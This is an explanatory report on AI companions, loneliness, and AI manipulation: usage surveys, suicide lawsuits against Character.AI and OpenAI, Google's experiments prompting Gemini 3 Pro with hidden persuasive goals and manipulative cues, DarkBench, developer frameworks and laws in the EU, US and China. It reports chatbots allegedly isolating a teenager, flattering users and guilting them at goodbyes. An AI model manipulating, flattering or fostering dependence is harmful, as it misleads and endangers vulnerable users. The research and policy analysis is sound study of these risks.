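Companions may still help some people despite the null result on well-being. Early evidence of benefit came mostly from interviews with existing users, which tend to miss people who found the apps useless and deleted them. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by De Freitas and his co-authors, tested the effect experimentally. De Freitas says on Harvard Thinking that the loneliest participants got the most relief, though it was short-lived. He also points out that the experiments tested what the technology can do without the other incentives a commercial app may have.

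The relief from loneliness seems to involve more than distraction. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, reports that talking to a companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-focused assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study it covers, daily texting with a companion helped less than daily texting with a randomly chosen fellow participant, but the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage.

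Comparison with a stranger is a modest standard, but a realistic one for someone who has nobody to call at two in the morning. A friend who already knows that person would probably help more, and can also introduce them to other people.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Replika had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. This counts against large effects in either direction, but the sample was too small to rule out modest ones.

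Participants who saw Replika as more human-like reported that it had a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. That impact could be helpful or harmful, because the measure counted only the size of the change. The researchers also did not vary how human-like Replika seemed, so a stronger desire for company may have made some people more likely both to see it as human-like and to notice an effect on their lives.

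Relief and dependence can occur in the same person. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research by Liu and colleagues that identified a group of "satisfied dependents" among users of AI companions. This group reported less loneliness and more problematic use. Asking about only one of these would therefore miss either the benefit or the dependence.

Whether this combination is bad for someone depends on what the chatbot replaces. A housebound user who talks to a companion chatbot every night may gain comfort and give up only an hour of television. A user who wanted help making friends loses a reason to go out and meet people, because the chatbot already provides comfort. A trial that averages results across these two users could find no effect on well-being even though the chatbot helped one and harmed the other.

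### How many people use chatbots this way

Estimates vary with the wording of the question. The Next Web (2026) reports that 10 percent of American adults surveyed by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, said they used chatbots for emotional support and 4 percent for companionship. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that, in the same survey, 20 percent of people aged 18 to 29 had used chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with 2 percent of those aged 65 and over. Pew's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found figures for teenagers close to the adult average.

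*The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports a much higher figure from a survey for Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. It classes 27 percent of American adults who use the internet as "companion users", meaning that they use chatbots at least a few times a year and for at least one of seven purposes. These include romantic chat, companionship when lonely and advice on personal matters, but also amusement, so people who use chatbots only to amuse themselves could be counted.

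Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* reports an even higher figure from a smaller survey for George Mason University.

| Survey | People asked | Use the question covered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 2026 | American adults | Ever, "for companionship" | 4% |
| Pew, February 2026 | American adults | Ever, "for emotional support or advice" | 10% |
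| Pew, autumn 2025 | Americans aged 13 to 17 | Ever, to get emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Pew, autumn 2025 | Americans aged 13 to 17 | Ever, to have casual conversations | 16% |
| Rainie and Husser, May 2026 | American adult internet users | Any of seven personal, social or playful uses | 27% |
| Kirk and colleagues | British adults in the four-week trial | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | 33% |
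| George Mason University, December 2025 | 507 adults | To help manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs | 54% |

Some reported figures for teenagers are higher. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which about three quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion, but trying one is very different from turning to it for emotional support.

The companion users' answers in the Elon survey are more informative about attachment than the headline total. The Imagining the Digital Future Center reports that 31 percent of these users considered their chatbot a friend and 38 percent agreed that they would feel a personal loss if they could no longer interact with AI. Eleven percent would rather talk to it than to friends or family, a group equal to about 3 percent of adult internet users. These answers are self-reported, and a person who would miss a chatbot is not necessarily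 dependent on it.

In the British sample, 68 percent of people who had used AI for social or emotional purposes had used general assistants such as ChatGPT, and 5 percent had used products designed for companionship. Safeguards that cover only products sold as companions would miss most of this use.

### Lawsuits over deaths

Families have sued AI companies after relatives who had confided in chatbots died by suicide. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in a federal court in Florida over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*). She alleged that he had become dependent on chatbots that acted as a romantic partner and a therapist, and that the company had designed its product to draw children in without adequate protection. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. Courts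 assume at that stage that the alleged facts are true, so the judge did not decide whether the chatbot had caused the death. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California court in August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies that it caused the death and says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, some over deaths and others over delusions or breakdowns.

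The chat records can show what a chatbot wrote, and the complaints in these cases quote them at length. The news article *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* reports that Character.AI stopped offering its chatbots to under-18s after public outcry and lawsuits over two teenagers' suicides. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, a weakness that tests with short exchanges would tend to miss.

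No one can tell from the records what would have happened without the chatbot. A young person may seek out a chatbot because they are already in despair, and the conversations may then make things worse, make no difference or delay a crisis. A settlement does not establish this either, since companies settle for many reasons, including cost and publicity.

Lawsuits also cannot show how often chatbots contribute to suicide. They come from families who found the conversations, connected them with the death and obtained a lawyer. Nobody has a comparable count of people whom a chatbot persuaded to seek help. Among hundreds of millions of users, some would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect. Doctors treat such reports about a new drug as a reason to investigate, and the same approach makes sense here. A single well-documented conversation can reveal a dangerous failure that a company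 should fix, even if it is rare.

### Attachment without manipulation

The trials show that a model can make people attached to it even when no company is trying to keep them using it. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, the model had no target for how long people spent with it and did not learn from their reactions. It did claim experiences it had never had, which comes close to deception. But the researchers changed many behaviours at once, so the attachment may have come from the false claims or from the model's friendliness and jokes.

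Some of the conduct alleged in the lawsuits would be manipulative if it happened as described. Discouraging a teenager from confiding in his family, for example, cuts him off from people who could challenge the chatbot's advice. Companion apps that make users feel guilty for saying goodbye are a clearer case of manipulation.

Attachment can do harm without any of this. The user who wanted help making friends ended up staying in, though it would be hard to identify any message in which the assistant wronged them.

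Users can also be hurt by losing a companion chatbot. *Irresponsible Counselors* describes research on Replika users who felt intense loss when the company changed the chatbot or ended the relationship. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, people who had come to rely on it for emotional support objected. OpenAI had good reason to withdraw a model known for flattery, but these users lost something they depended on, and a ban on manipulative messages would not have prevented that.

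## Testing models for manipulation and for human-like behaviour

Before releasing an assistant, a developer can test whether it manipulates people. Some tests measure its propensity to manipulate, or how often it uses manipulative techniques. Others measure its efficacy, or how much people's beliefs or behaviour change after they talk to it, compared with a control group. An insurance assistant that tries to frighten every customer about floods has a high propensity even if nobody buys a policy. An assistant that makes only one misleading remark has a low propensity, but its efficacy is high if thousands of customers buy policies because of it.

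Akbulut and colleagues, who work at Google, tested the company's language model Gemini 3 Pro. They measured propensity as a stand-in for process harm and efficacy as a stand-in for outcome harm.

### Nine experiments in three countries

The researchers ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, gave their opinion again, and then had a chance to act on it.

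- In the policy experiments, they considered a proposal from their own country, such as letting British police use live facial recognition in public. They could then sign a petition or donate part of their bonus to a campaign group.
- In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one. They could then ask to speak to an adviser or stake an extra bonus on their strategy.
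- In health, they chose between two supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that works within 20 minutes but often causes grogginess and a slower one with few side effects. They could then ask for a health adviser or give up part of their bonus for a trial.

The campaign groups, funds and supplements did not exist, and the researchers debriefed everyone afterwards.

Two groups learned about the subject by chatting with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns. In both, the model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the proposal. Its instructions for one group were to use particular manipulative techniques. Its instructions for the other did not mention these techniques and prohibited inventing misinformation or deceiving the participant. The control group turned over six cards with short arguments, which also favoured one side.

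### How often the model used manipulative cues

The researchers looked for eight "manipulative cues": appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning another group, casting doubt on other people or institutions, making someone doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. A second language model checked every reply from the policy experiments. It found at least one cue in 30.3 percent of replies when the instructions asked for manipulative cues, and in 8.8 percent when the tested model had only a hidden goal.

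If 8.8 percent of replies contain a cue, the share of conversations that contain at least one can be much higher. If cues occurred independently, a conversation with five replies would have a 1 − (1 − 0.088)⁵ chance of containing at least one, or about 37 percent. The share would be lower if the cues were concentrated in a few people's conversations, and higher if conversations were longer.

The researchers also had the model talk to other language models that played the participants. The judge found cues in 64.5 percent of replies when the model had the manipulative instructions, 22.3 percent when it had only a hidden goal, and 1.9 percent when it only had to help the person decide. The last figure suggests that the hidden goal prompted most of the cues in the second case. The first two rates are more than twice those with real people, so simulated users are a poor guide to how often a model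 will manipulate the public.

All these figures depend on the judge's accuracy. On clear examples, it matched outside experts 95 percent of the time. On difficult examples, chosen because an earlier version of the judge had flagged them, it matched human raters only 57 percent of the time, and experts agreed with ordinary raters no more than chance would predict. The large gap between the results for the two sets of instructions is therefore more trustworthy than the percentage for either set.

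The list of cues also leaves out flattery and misleading omissions, so a judge using it would not flag the insurance assistant that did not mention floods.

### How far people changed

Akbulut and colleagues counted two kinds of change in belief. People who started neutral or on the model's side had "strengthened" their belief if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. People who started on the other side had "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint. These cut-offs discard some information, since a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip but a move from 10 to 49 does not.

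The table gives the share of people with each outcome, calculated from the counts in the paper's appendix.

| Outcome | Chat, told to manipulate | Chat, hidden goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened belief | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: flipped belief | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: signed petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: strengthened belief | 49% | 42% | 17% |
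| Finance: flipped belief | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: strengthened belief | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: flipped belief | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The paper reports these results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. In finance, 316 people strengthened their belief after talking to the model told to manipulate, and 328 did not. With the cards, 99 did and 489 did not. The odds ratio is therefore (316 ÷ 328) ÷ (99 ÷ 489), or about 4.76, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.65 to 6.21.

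The chat strengthened beliefs about three times as often, with shares of 49 and 17 percent. The odds ratio is higher, at almost five, because odds ratios exaggerate differences when an outcome is common.

The finance result is also partly due to the weakness of the cards, which strengthened the beliefs of only 17 percent of people on finance, compared with 47 percent on policy and 58 percent on health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that chatting helped people understand the technical details of the funds.

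In health, the model did less well against the cards, and the version with only a hidden goal strengthened people's beliefs significantly less often than the cards did. The cards may have been more convincing because the researchers presented them as reviews by people who had tried the supplements. Participants also thought less of the model in health than in policy, rating the version with only a hidden goal 2.8 out of 5 for being knowledgeable, compared with 4.3 in policy. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's built-in safeguards on health made it stick closely to its instructions and repeat itself.

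Instructions to manipulate often made no clear difference to the outcome. The two versions of the chat differed significantly in only three of the 12 rows of the table: strengthened beliefs in finance, and both kinds of belief change in health. In policy, the only area where the researchers counted cues, the manipulative instructions more than tripled the rate of cues but did not significantly change any of the four outcomes.

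In health, one of the exceptions, the model flipped 55 percent of people's beliefs when told to manipulate and 41 percent when it had only a hidden goal. This gap may be due to the extra cues or to the hidden-goal version's instruction not to deceive anyone.

Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while participants in Britain and the United States differed significantly from each other in five of 12. In policy and health, participants in India were more willing to sign, donate or pay, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs.

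These comparisons combine the chat and card groups, so they do not show that AI manipulation works better in one country than in another. People in one country may simply be more willing to sign petitions, and the policy proposals also differed between countries. The results still support the researchers' warning that a test in one country may not predict what happens in another.

### Why fear and guilt went with less change

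Akbulut and colleagues also found that appeals to fear or guilt in a conversation correlated with less change in people's beliefs and behaviour. Maligning another group and casting doubt on other people or institutions correlated with more change in beliefs. These results correct an earlier version, in which the team had made an error in filtering the data.

The researchers do not explain the pattern, and at least two explanations fit it. People may notice appeals to fear and guilt and resent them, much as users of companion apps grew angry at needy replies to their goodbyes. Or the model may have turned to fear and guilt because people were already resisting. To find out which is right, researchers would have to randomly assign the cues the model used with each person.

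Some of the links may also be due to chance, because the researchers tested many combinations of cue and outcome without adjusting for the number of tests. About one in 20 such tests will look significant even if no real link exists. It is too early to conclude that frightening people does not work and is therefore harmless.

### What the comparison with cards leaves open

The efficacy figures also count changes that fair arguments produced, so they cannot show how much manipulation contributed. In the policy experiments, the judge found no manipulative cue in more than 90 percent of the replies from the model with only a hidden goal, yet these chats changed about as many minds as the ones with far more cues. Ordinary arguments may have caused most of these changes, or the model may have misled people by selecting facts in ways the judge did not count.

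The comparison with the cards does not show whether manipulation made the difference, because an honest chatbot might also have outperformed them. In the political experiments described earlier, chats persuaded people more than written messages did, without any instruction to manipulate.

The missing comparison is a chat in which the model openly argues for the same side, using only accurate and relevant points. If the manipulative chat changed more minds than this one, the difference would be evidence of what manipulation adds. A neutral chat would also help, because the cards pushed people towards one side too. The odds ratios therefore measure how much more effective the chat was than the cards, and may understate the chat's effect compared with no persuasion.

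The experiments show that people can miss one-sidedness. In the policy chats, participants rated how far the model had given them a "balanced and objective perspective". The version told to manipulate averaged 3.5 out of 5 and the version with only a hidden goal averaged 3.7, although both were secretly arguing for one side. A company that relied on user ratings would have had little warning of this bias.

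### Benchmarks for manipulation and human-likeness

An experiment with 10,000 people is too slow and expensive to repeat for every model update. Developers can run a benchmark much more often. A benchmark is a standard set of test prompts with a fixed way of scoring the replies, so anyone can use it to compare models.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to "dark patterns", designs that steer users towards choices they would not otherwise make. The benchmark covers tactics such as sycophancy, keeping users in the conversation, and "sneaking", which means slipping in something the user did not ask for. Each test is a single exchange. For example, the user might say good night, and the test would check whether the reply tries to prolong the chat.

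Such a score depends on what its designers count as manipulative. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of patterns and prompts may reflect their own assumptions. They also warn that someone could use the benchmark to train a model to show more dark patterns. Any automatic score for manipulation carries this risk, because a developer can train a model to raise the score as easily as to lower it.

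Testing a single exchange also misses behaviour that develops during a conversation. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim et al., 2025) therefore tests for human-like behaviour over five turns. One language model plays a user in eight scenarios, and the model under test replies. Three other models then check the replies for 13 human-like behaviours, while a simple count tracks words such as "I". The researchers ran hundreds of these conversations with each of four models from 2024: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large.

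Counting these behaviours is useful only if they affect how people see a model. Ibrahim and colleagues checked this by having 1,101 people talk to either a highly or a minimally human-like system, then comparing the two groups' impressions with how often the behaviours occurred. This check links the score to perception, but not to trust or influence. The distinction matters because in the six-country experiment described earlier, the human-like chatbot seemed more human, but people did not trust it more.

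DarkBench has a similar gap, since a reply can fit a dark pattern without affecting anyone. Akbulut and colleagues hoped that counts of manipulative cues might predict a model's effect on people, which would let developers replace some human experiments with automatic tests, but they found no consistent link. A low score on a manipulation benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model will not change people's minds, though it does suggest that the model will wrong fewer people by trying to manipulate them.

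### What developers test before release

In September 2025, Google announced a formal threshold for manipulation as part of its rules for severe risks from its most advanced models (Google DeepMind, 2025). A company representative told Axios that Google had developed new tests involving human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google first published the efficacy results from the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues in its documents for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The later paper added the counts of manipulative cues and the detailed results by subject and country.

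Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for manipulation in version 3.1, the latest that Google DeepMind listed at the end of July 2026. A model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and the change is likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

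A model that reaches the threshold needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before Google releases it to the public. In judging that risk, Google may consider whether other companies already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards. This is reasonable for a single release, because withholding one model achieves little if people can use another. But if every company reasoned this way, each could justify its release by pointing to the others.

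The framework does not define "substantially" numerically, so outsiders cannot tell how close an odds ratio of 4.76 is to the threshold. It also calls for a full assessment before a new model's first release, but reassessment only if a later version is meaningfully more capable. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 made the model more flattering without obviously making it more capable. A similar change to a Google model might not trigger a new assessment under these rules, although the company has other safety practices.

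OpenAI, by contrast, has removed persuasion from its list of risks to track. In December 2023, it listed persuasion as one of four risk categories, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. In April 2025, its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the list to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its published rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. According to Fortune (2025), experts were divided over the framework's changes as a whole, with some praising its clearer categories and others raising concerns.

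A risk qualifies for tracking under the 2025 framework only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm is immediate or impossible to undo. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Persuasion fits these criteria badly because its effects often fade within months and people have always persuaded each other. But the criteria also exclude harm that builds up slowly across millions of private conversations, which is the kind many researchers fear from assistants.

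OpenAI brought manipulation back into its documents in May 2026, listing harmful manipulation as one of four major risks in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The framework explains how the company meets new legal requirements, including the EU's code of practice. It sets out three severity levels for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring models after release may address this risk better than testing them beforehand.

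That argument is strongest for influence operations, in which someone uses a model to write propaganda for many accounts. A company that monitors its users may spot such a campaign, but a test of one conversation cannot reveal it. The argument is weaker for an assistant that misleads its own users, because monitoring detects the problem only after people have been exposed. Akbulut and colleagues studied this second danger and left out the use of models to produce material for campaigns. Both companies use the phrase "harmful manipulation", but they concentrate on different dangers.

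In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August the company was rewriting it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The rewrite followed concerns about cybersecurity, so it will not necessarily restore persuasion to the framework.

In April 2024, Anthropic, the company behind Claude, published research on measuring how persuasive its models are. Akbulut and colleagues cite Anthropic among the developers whose public documents refer to manipulation or related ideas. Such research can inform a release decision, but unlike a threshold, it does not commit a company to act when a model scores highly.

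### Gaps in the tests

The table compares how researchers measure persuasion, manipulation and human-likeness.

| | What they measure | Who has measured it | What the tests mostly miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Change in beliefs or actions compared with a control group | Hackenburg and colleagues; Lin and colleagues; Akbulut and colleagues | Whether the means were fair; repeated use; voice; people in distress; effects on groups |
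| Manipulation | How often replies contain manipulative cues or dark patterns | Akbulut and colleagues; Kran, Nguyen and colleagues | Omissions; tactics that unfold over weeks; voice; replies reserved for vulnerable users; coordinated campaigns |
| Human-likeness | How often replies contain human-like behaviours, and how human or close the model seems | Ibrahim and colleagues; Schimmelpfennig and colleagues; Kirk and colleagues | Voice; users who are lonely or very young; in most tests, long use |

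The month-long trials by Kirk and colleagues and by Fang, Liu and colleagues began to provide the missing evidence on extended use. But they did not establish whether users who are attached to an assistant are easier to mislead, and a five-turn benchmark cannot test this.

Vulnerable users are harder to study. Ethical rules limit what researchers may do to people who are ill, grieving or very young, and averages hide effects on small groups. Akbulut and colleagues had about 370 people for each version of each experiment. If a model manipulated only the most susceptible 2 percent, as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, it would affect about seven of those people. The number of participants who experience an outcome would often vary by ten through chance alone if the outcome is one that half of them experience, so the experiment would probably miss the effect even if all seven changed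 their minds.

A larger sample would help only if it included such people, and there may be none among the paid volunteers on survey sites. Developers could instead look for them in real conversations, as OpenAI did when it searched millions of chats for signs of emotional reliance. This would show how a model treats someone who mentions being lonely or afraid, without exposing anyone to an experiment, but companies would have to examine some of their users' most private messages.

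These tests all involve one person talking to one model, so they don't measure what happens when people discuss what they have learned with friends and relatives. If an assistant nudges millions of users towards the same opinion, they may hear it from one another and mistake the repetition for independent agreement. To measure this, researchers could give the assistant to some towns or workplaces and not others, then survey everyone, including those who never used it.

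## Laws on manipulation and on human-like chatbots

The European Union bans manipulation by AI systems when it causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Rules on human-like chatbots mostly require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine, though some newer laws also restrict how a chatbot may behave. Persuasion by fair means is largely legal, even when it is very effective.

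### Why the law leaves most persuasion alone

Teachers, doctors, campaigners and advertisers try to change what people believe or do, so a ban on persuasion would prohibit many ordinary activities. It would also conflict with freedom of expression, which protects people's right to hear arguments as well as make them. For example, a voter who asks an assistant for the best case against a new tax wants a persuasive answer.

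In the United States, the First Amendment makes it especially hard to restrict speech based on its content. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children. Advertising has less protection. States may prohibit misleading commercial claims and can often require sellers to disclose plain facts, so a duty to say "this is an AI" is easier to defend in court than a ban on certain replies. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech. In Megan Garcia's case against Character Technologies, the judge declined at an early stage to hold that they were.

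European law also protects expression, but it gives governments more room to impose restrictions that are proportionate and have a legitimate aim. The EU's AI Act does not affect "lawful persuasion". The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (2025) describe this as influence that is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people free to decide, though it may appeal to emotions as well as reason. This is the narrow sense of "persuasion", which excludes manipulation. Personalised advertising can count as lawful persuasion unless it uses manipulative techniques or exploits vulnerabilities in harmful ways.

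### What the EU ban on manipulation requires

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since February 2025. It covers companies that supply AI systems and those that use them in their business. A system breaks the rule only if all of the following are true:

- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour.
- The distortion appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, so they decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
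- This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Companies that break the rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Partly because the fines are so high, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly. Its guidelines do not bind the courts, which ultimately decide what the law means.

Suppose a company earns a fee when customers of its investment app buy a speculative fund, and it trains the app's assistant to increase sales. The assistant learns that one customer responds to praise, so it tells her that she has a better instinct for markets than most professionals and says little about the risks. She puts €50,000 of her savings into the fund and loses €40,000.

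The customer can read every word of the flattery, so it is not subliminal. It may still be purposefully manipulative, which the Commission takes to mean designed, or objectively aiming, to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice. No human has to intend this. One of the Commission's examples is a system that learns to manipulate people because manipulation earns it better ratings in training, much like the models that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' approval. But the ban does not cover incidental manipulation if the company took suitable precautions against serious harm. A single gushing reply might be incidental, but a habit of praising customers just before they buy probably isn't. The remark about professionals could also count as a deceptive technique, because the assistant has no evidence for it.

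To show that behaviour was distorted, authorities must find a substantial influence, but they need not wait until it has taken full effect. They normally consider how an average member of the targeted group would respond. This test could excuse an assistant that flatters only the few customers who are susceptible to flattery, because the praise might not sway an average customer. The Commission therefore allows authorities to consider the effect on a specific individual when manipulation is highly personalised.

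The next question is whether the flattery impaired the customer's decision. An informed decision requires understanding the options and their risks, which she did not. It is harder to show that she would otherwise have kept her money. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, instructing the AI to manipulate people made no significant difference to how many of them invested a bonus. The company could argue that its customers would have bought the fund without the praise. The best evidence against this would be a comparison of sales by flattering and plain versions of the assistant, which the company may already have run.

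Losing most of one's savings is very likely to be significant harm. The Commission considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how vulnerable the victims are and how many people are affected. It also expects the effect on individuals to be significant in every case. If the assistant had instead flattered a million customers into wasting €20 each, they would have lost €20 million in total, but the ban might not apply. The ban is therefore poorly suited to addressing the worry that AI will cause many small harms very cheaply.

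Harm that the company could not have foreseen or controlled does not count either. An investment firm would struggle to argue that heavy losses from a speculative fund were unforeseeable. The savings case probably falls under the ban if the authorities can show that flattery influenced the decision.

EU consumer law may cover the €20 case. It prohibits misleading and aggressive selling even if it causes no significant harm, and the EU's highest court has held that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a consumer's choice. In the insurance case, a separate EU directive requires sellers to act honestly, fairly and in their customers' best interests.

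Human-likeness alone does not break Article 5. In one of the Commission's examples, a companion chatbot uses human-like features to become more appealing, and its users spend more time with it, which is legal if the chatbot is not likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. In another example, a companion chatbot can break the ban by making users emotionally dependent in ways that could lead to suicidal behaviour, which the Commission lists as a relevant psychological harm. A well-being chatbot that pushes users to exercise excessively without rest can also break the ban, even if its developer meant to keep them healthy.

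Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. Authorities do not have to show that the system impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision, since people with these vulnerabilities may already find that harder. Loneliness does not count as a vulnerability here because anyone can experience it, but a company that exploits lonely users may still break the general ban on manipulation.

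### Harmful manipulation in the Code of Practice

The AI Act also has rules for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. These developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that the code's signatories must assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

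The code covers the risk that models will strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. It mentions persuasion, deception and personalised targeting, especially in conversations with several turns where people cannot reasonably detect the influence. Signatories must test for the risk, decide whether it is acceptable and reduce it if it isn't.

The code thus treats persuasion as a capability that can become dangerous at scale, although the AI Act does not ban persuasion itself. The code and Article 5 also cover different cases. An assistant that uses flattery to get a few hundred customers to hand over their savings could break Article 5 without threatening a large population. Under the code, a developer might have to reduce a model's ability to manipulate voters before the model has harmed anyone.

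### Telling users that they are talking to a machine

Under Article 50 of the AI Act, developers of systems that talk to people must design them so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person.

This duty to inform users has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments, came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but not this duty, as the law-firm briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. It also gave developers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect.

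New York has required companion chatbots to give users notices since November 2025. The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* says companies must tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. Companies must also have a procedure for detecting and responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

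California's Senate Bill 243 has applied to companion chatbots since January 2026. It requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. If the company knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must disclose that it is AI and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Companies must also have a procedure for conversations about suicide. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for damages.

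These notices help most when people might otherwise mistake a chatbot for a person. In the vaccine experiment by Ballot and colleagues, the AI was more persuasive when it passed as a person. But people who open ChatGPT or a companion app generally know they are talking to an AI, so the exception in Article 50 may mean that the company does not have to tell them.

People can become attached to a chatbot even when they know it is a machine, as the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues showed. The Commission also accepts that a chatbot can distort people's behaviour despite a notice that it is a machine, so a company that manipulates its users cannot use such a notice as a defence.

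Many attached users will not see the three-hour reminders. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues talked to the model for only five to ten minutes a day, so they would never have seen one. Researchers could test whether reminders help people who talk for longer by randomly assigning companion users to receive them or not, then comparing how much time each group spends with friends. They should also check for harm, since a lonely person may not benefit from being reminded that the chatbot is not a person.

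A notice about what the company wants may be more useful than one saying that the assistant is a machine. Someone comparing insurance policies gains little from learning that it is a machine, but could be more careful after learning that the company earns a commission. The warning about ChatGPT's political bias, for instance, made it somewhat less persuasive.

### Restrictions on how chatbots behave

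China regulates the relationship between users and chatbots more directly. Five government agencies issued rules for human-like AI services in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. The rules forbid services from catering excessively to users, inducing emotional dependence or damaging users' real relationships, as quoted in TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’* (2026). Article 19 requires services to give users a convenient way to leave, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. A companion that ignored a user's goodbye, as some of those studied by De Freitas and colleagues did, could conflict with both these prohibitions and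 Article 19.

Besides protecting consumers, the Chinese rules aim to protect national security and the public interest, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). TechRadar reports that companion chatbots from ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had to be evaluated before they could return to the public.

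New York's governor signed a much stricter law for minors on 28 October 2026. The bill, published as the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It lists 12 "unsafe" features that companies may not offer to users under 18. For example, a chatbot may not:

- suggest that it is human, alive or experiences human emotions
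- imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure
- present a reply as its personal opinion or make emotional appeals
- flatter the user or behave sycophantically
- ask about the user's emotions without being prompted
- use health or other personal information that the user shared in an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago
- encourage the user to keep conversations secret, withdraw from others or avoid seeking help.

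The list also covers content that promotes self-harm or drug abuse, sexually explicit material, and replies that put engagement before safety. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, as well as damages and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and the algorithms trained on it.

Despite its title, the law covers general assistants such as ChatGPT as well as companion apps, because it applies to generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation in ordinary language. A customer service chatbot is exempt if it cannot discuss anything else.

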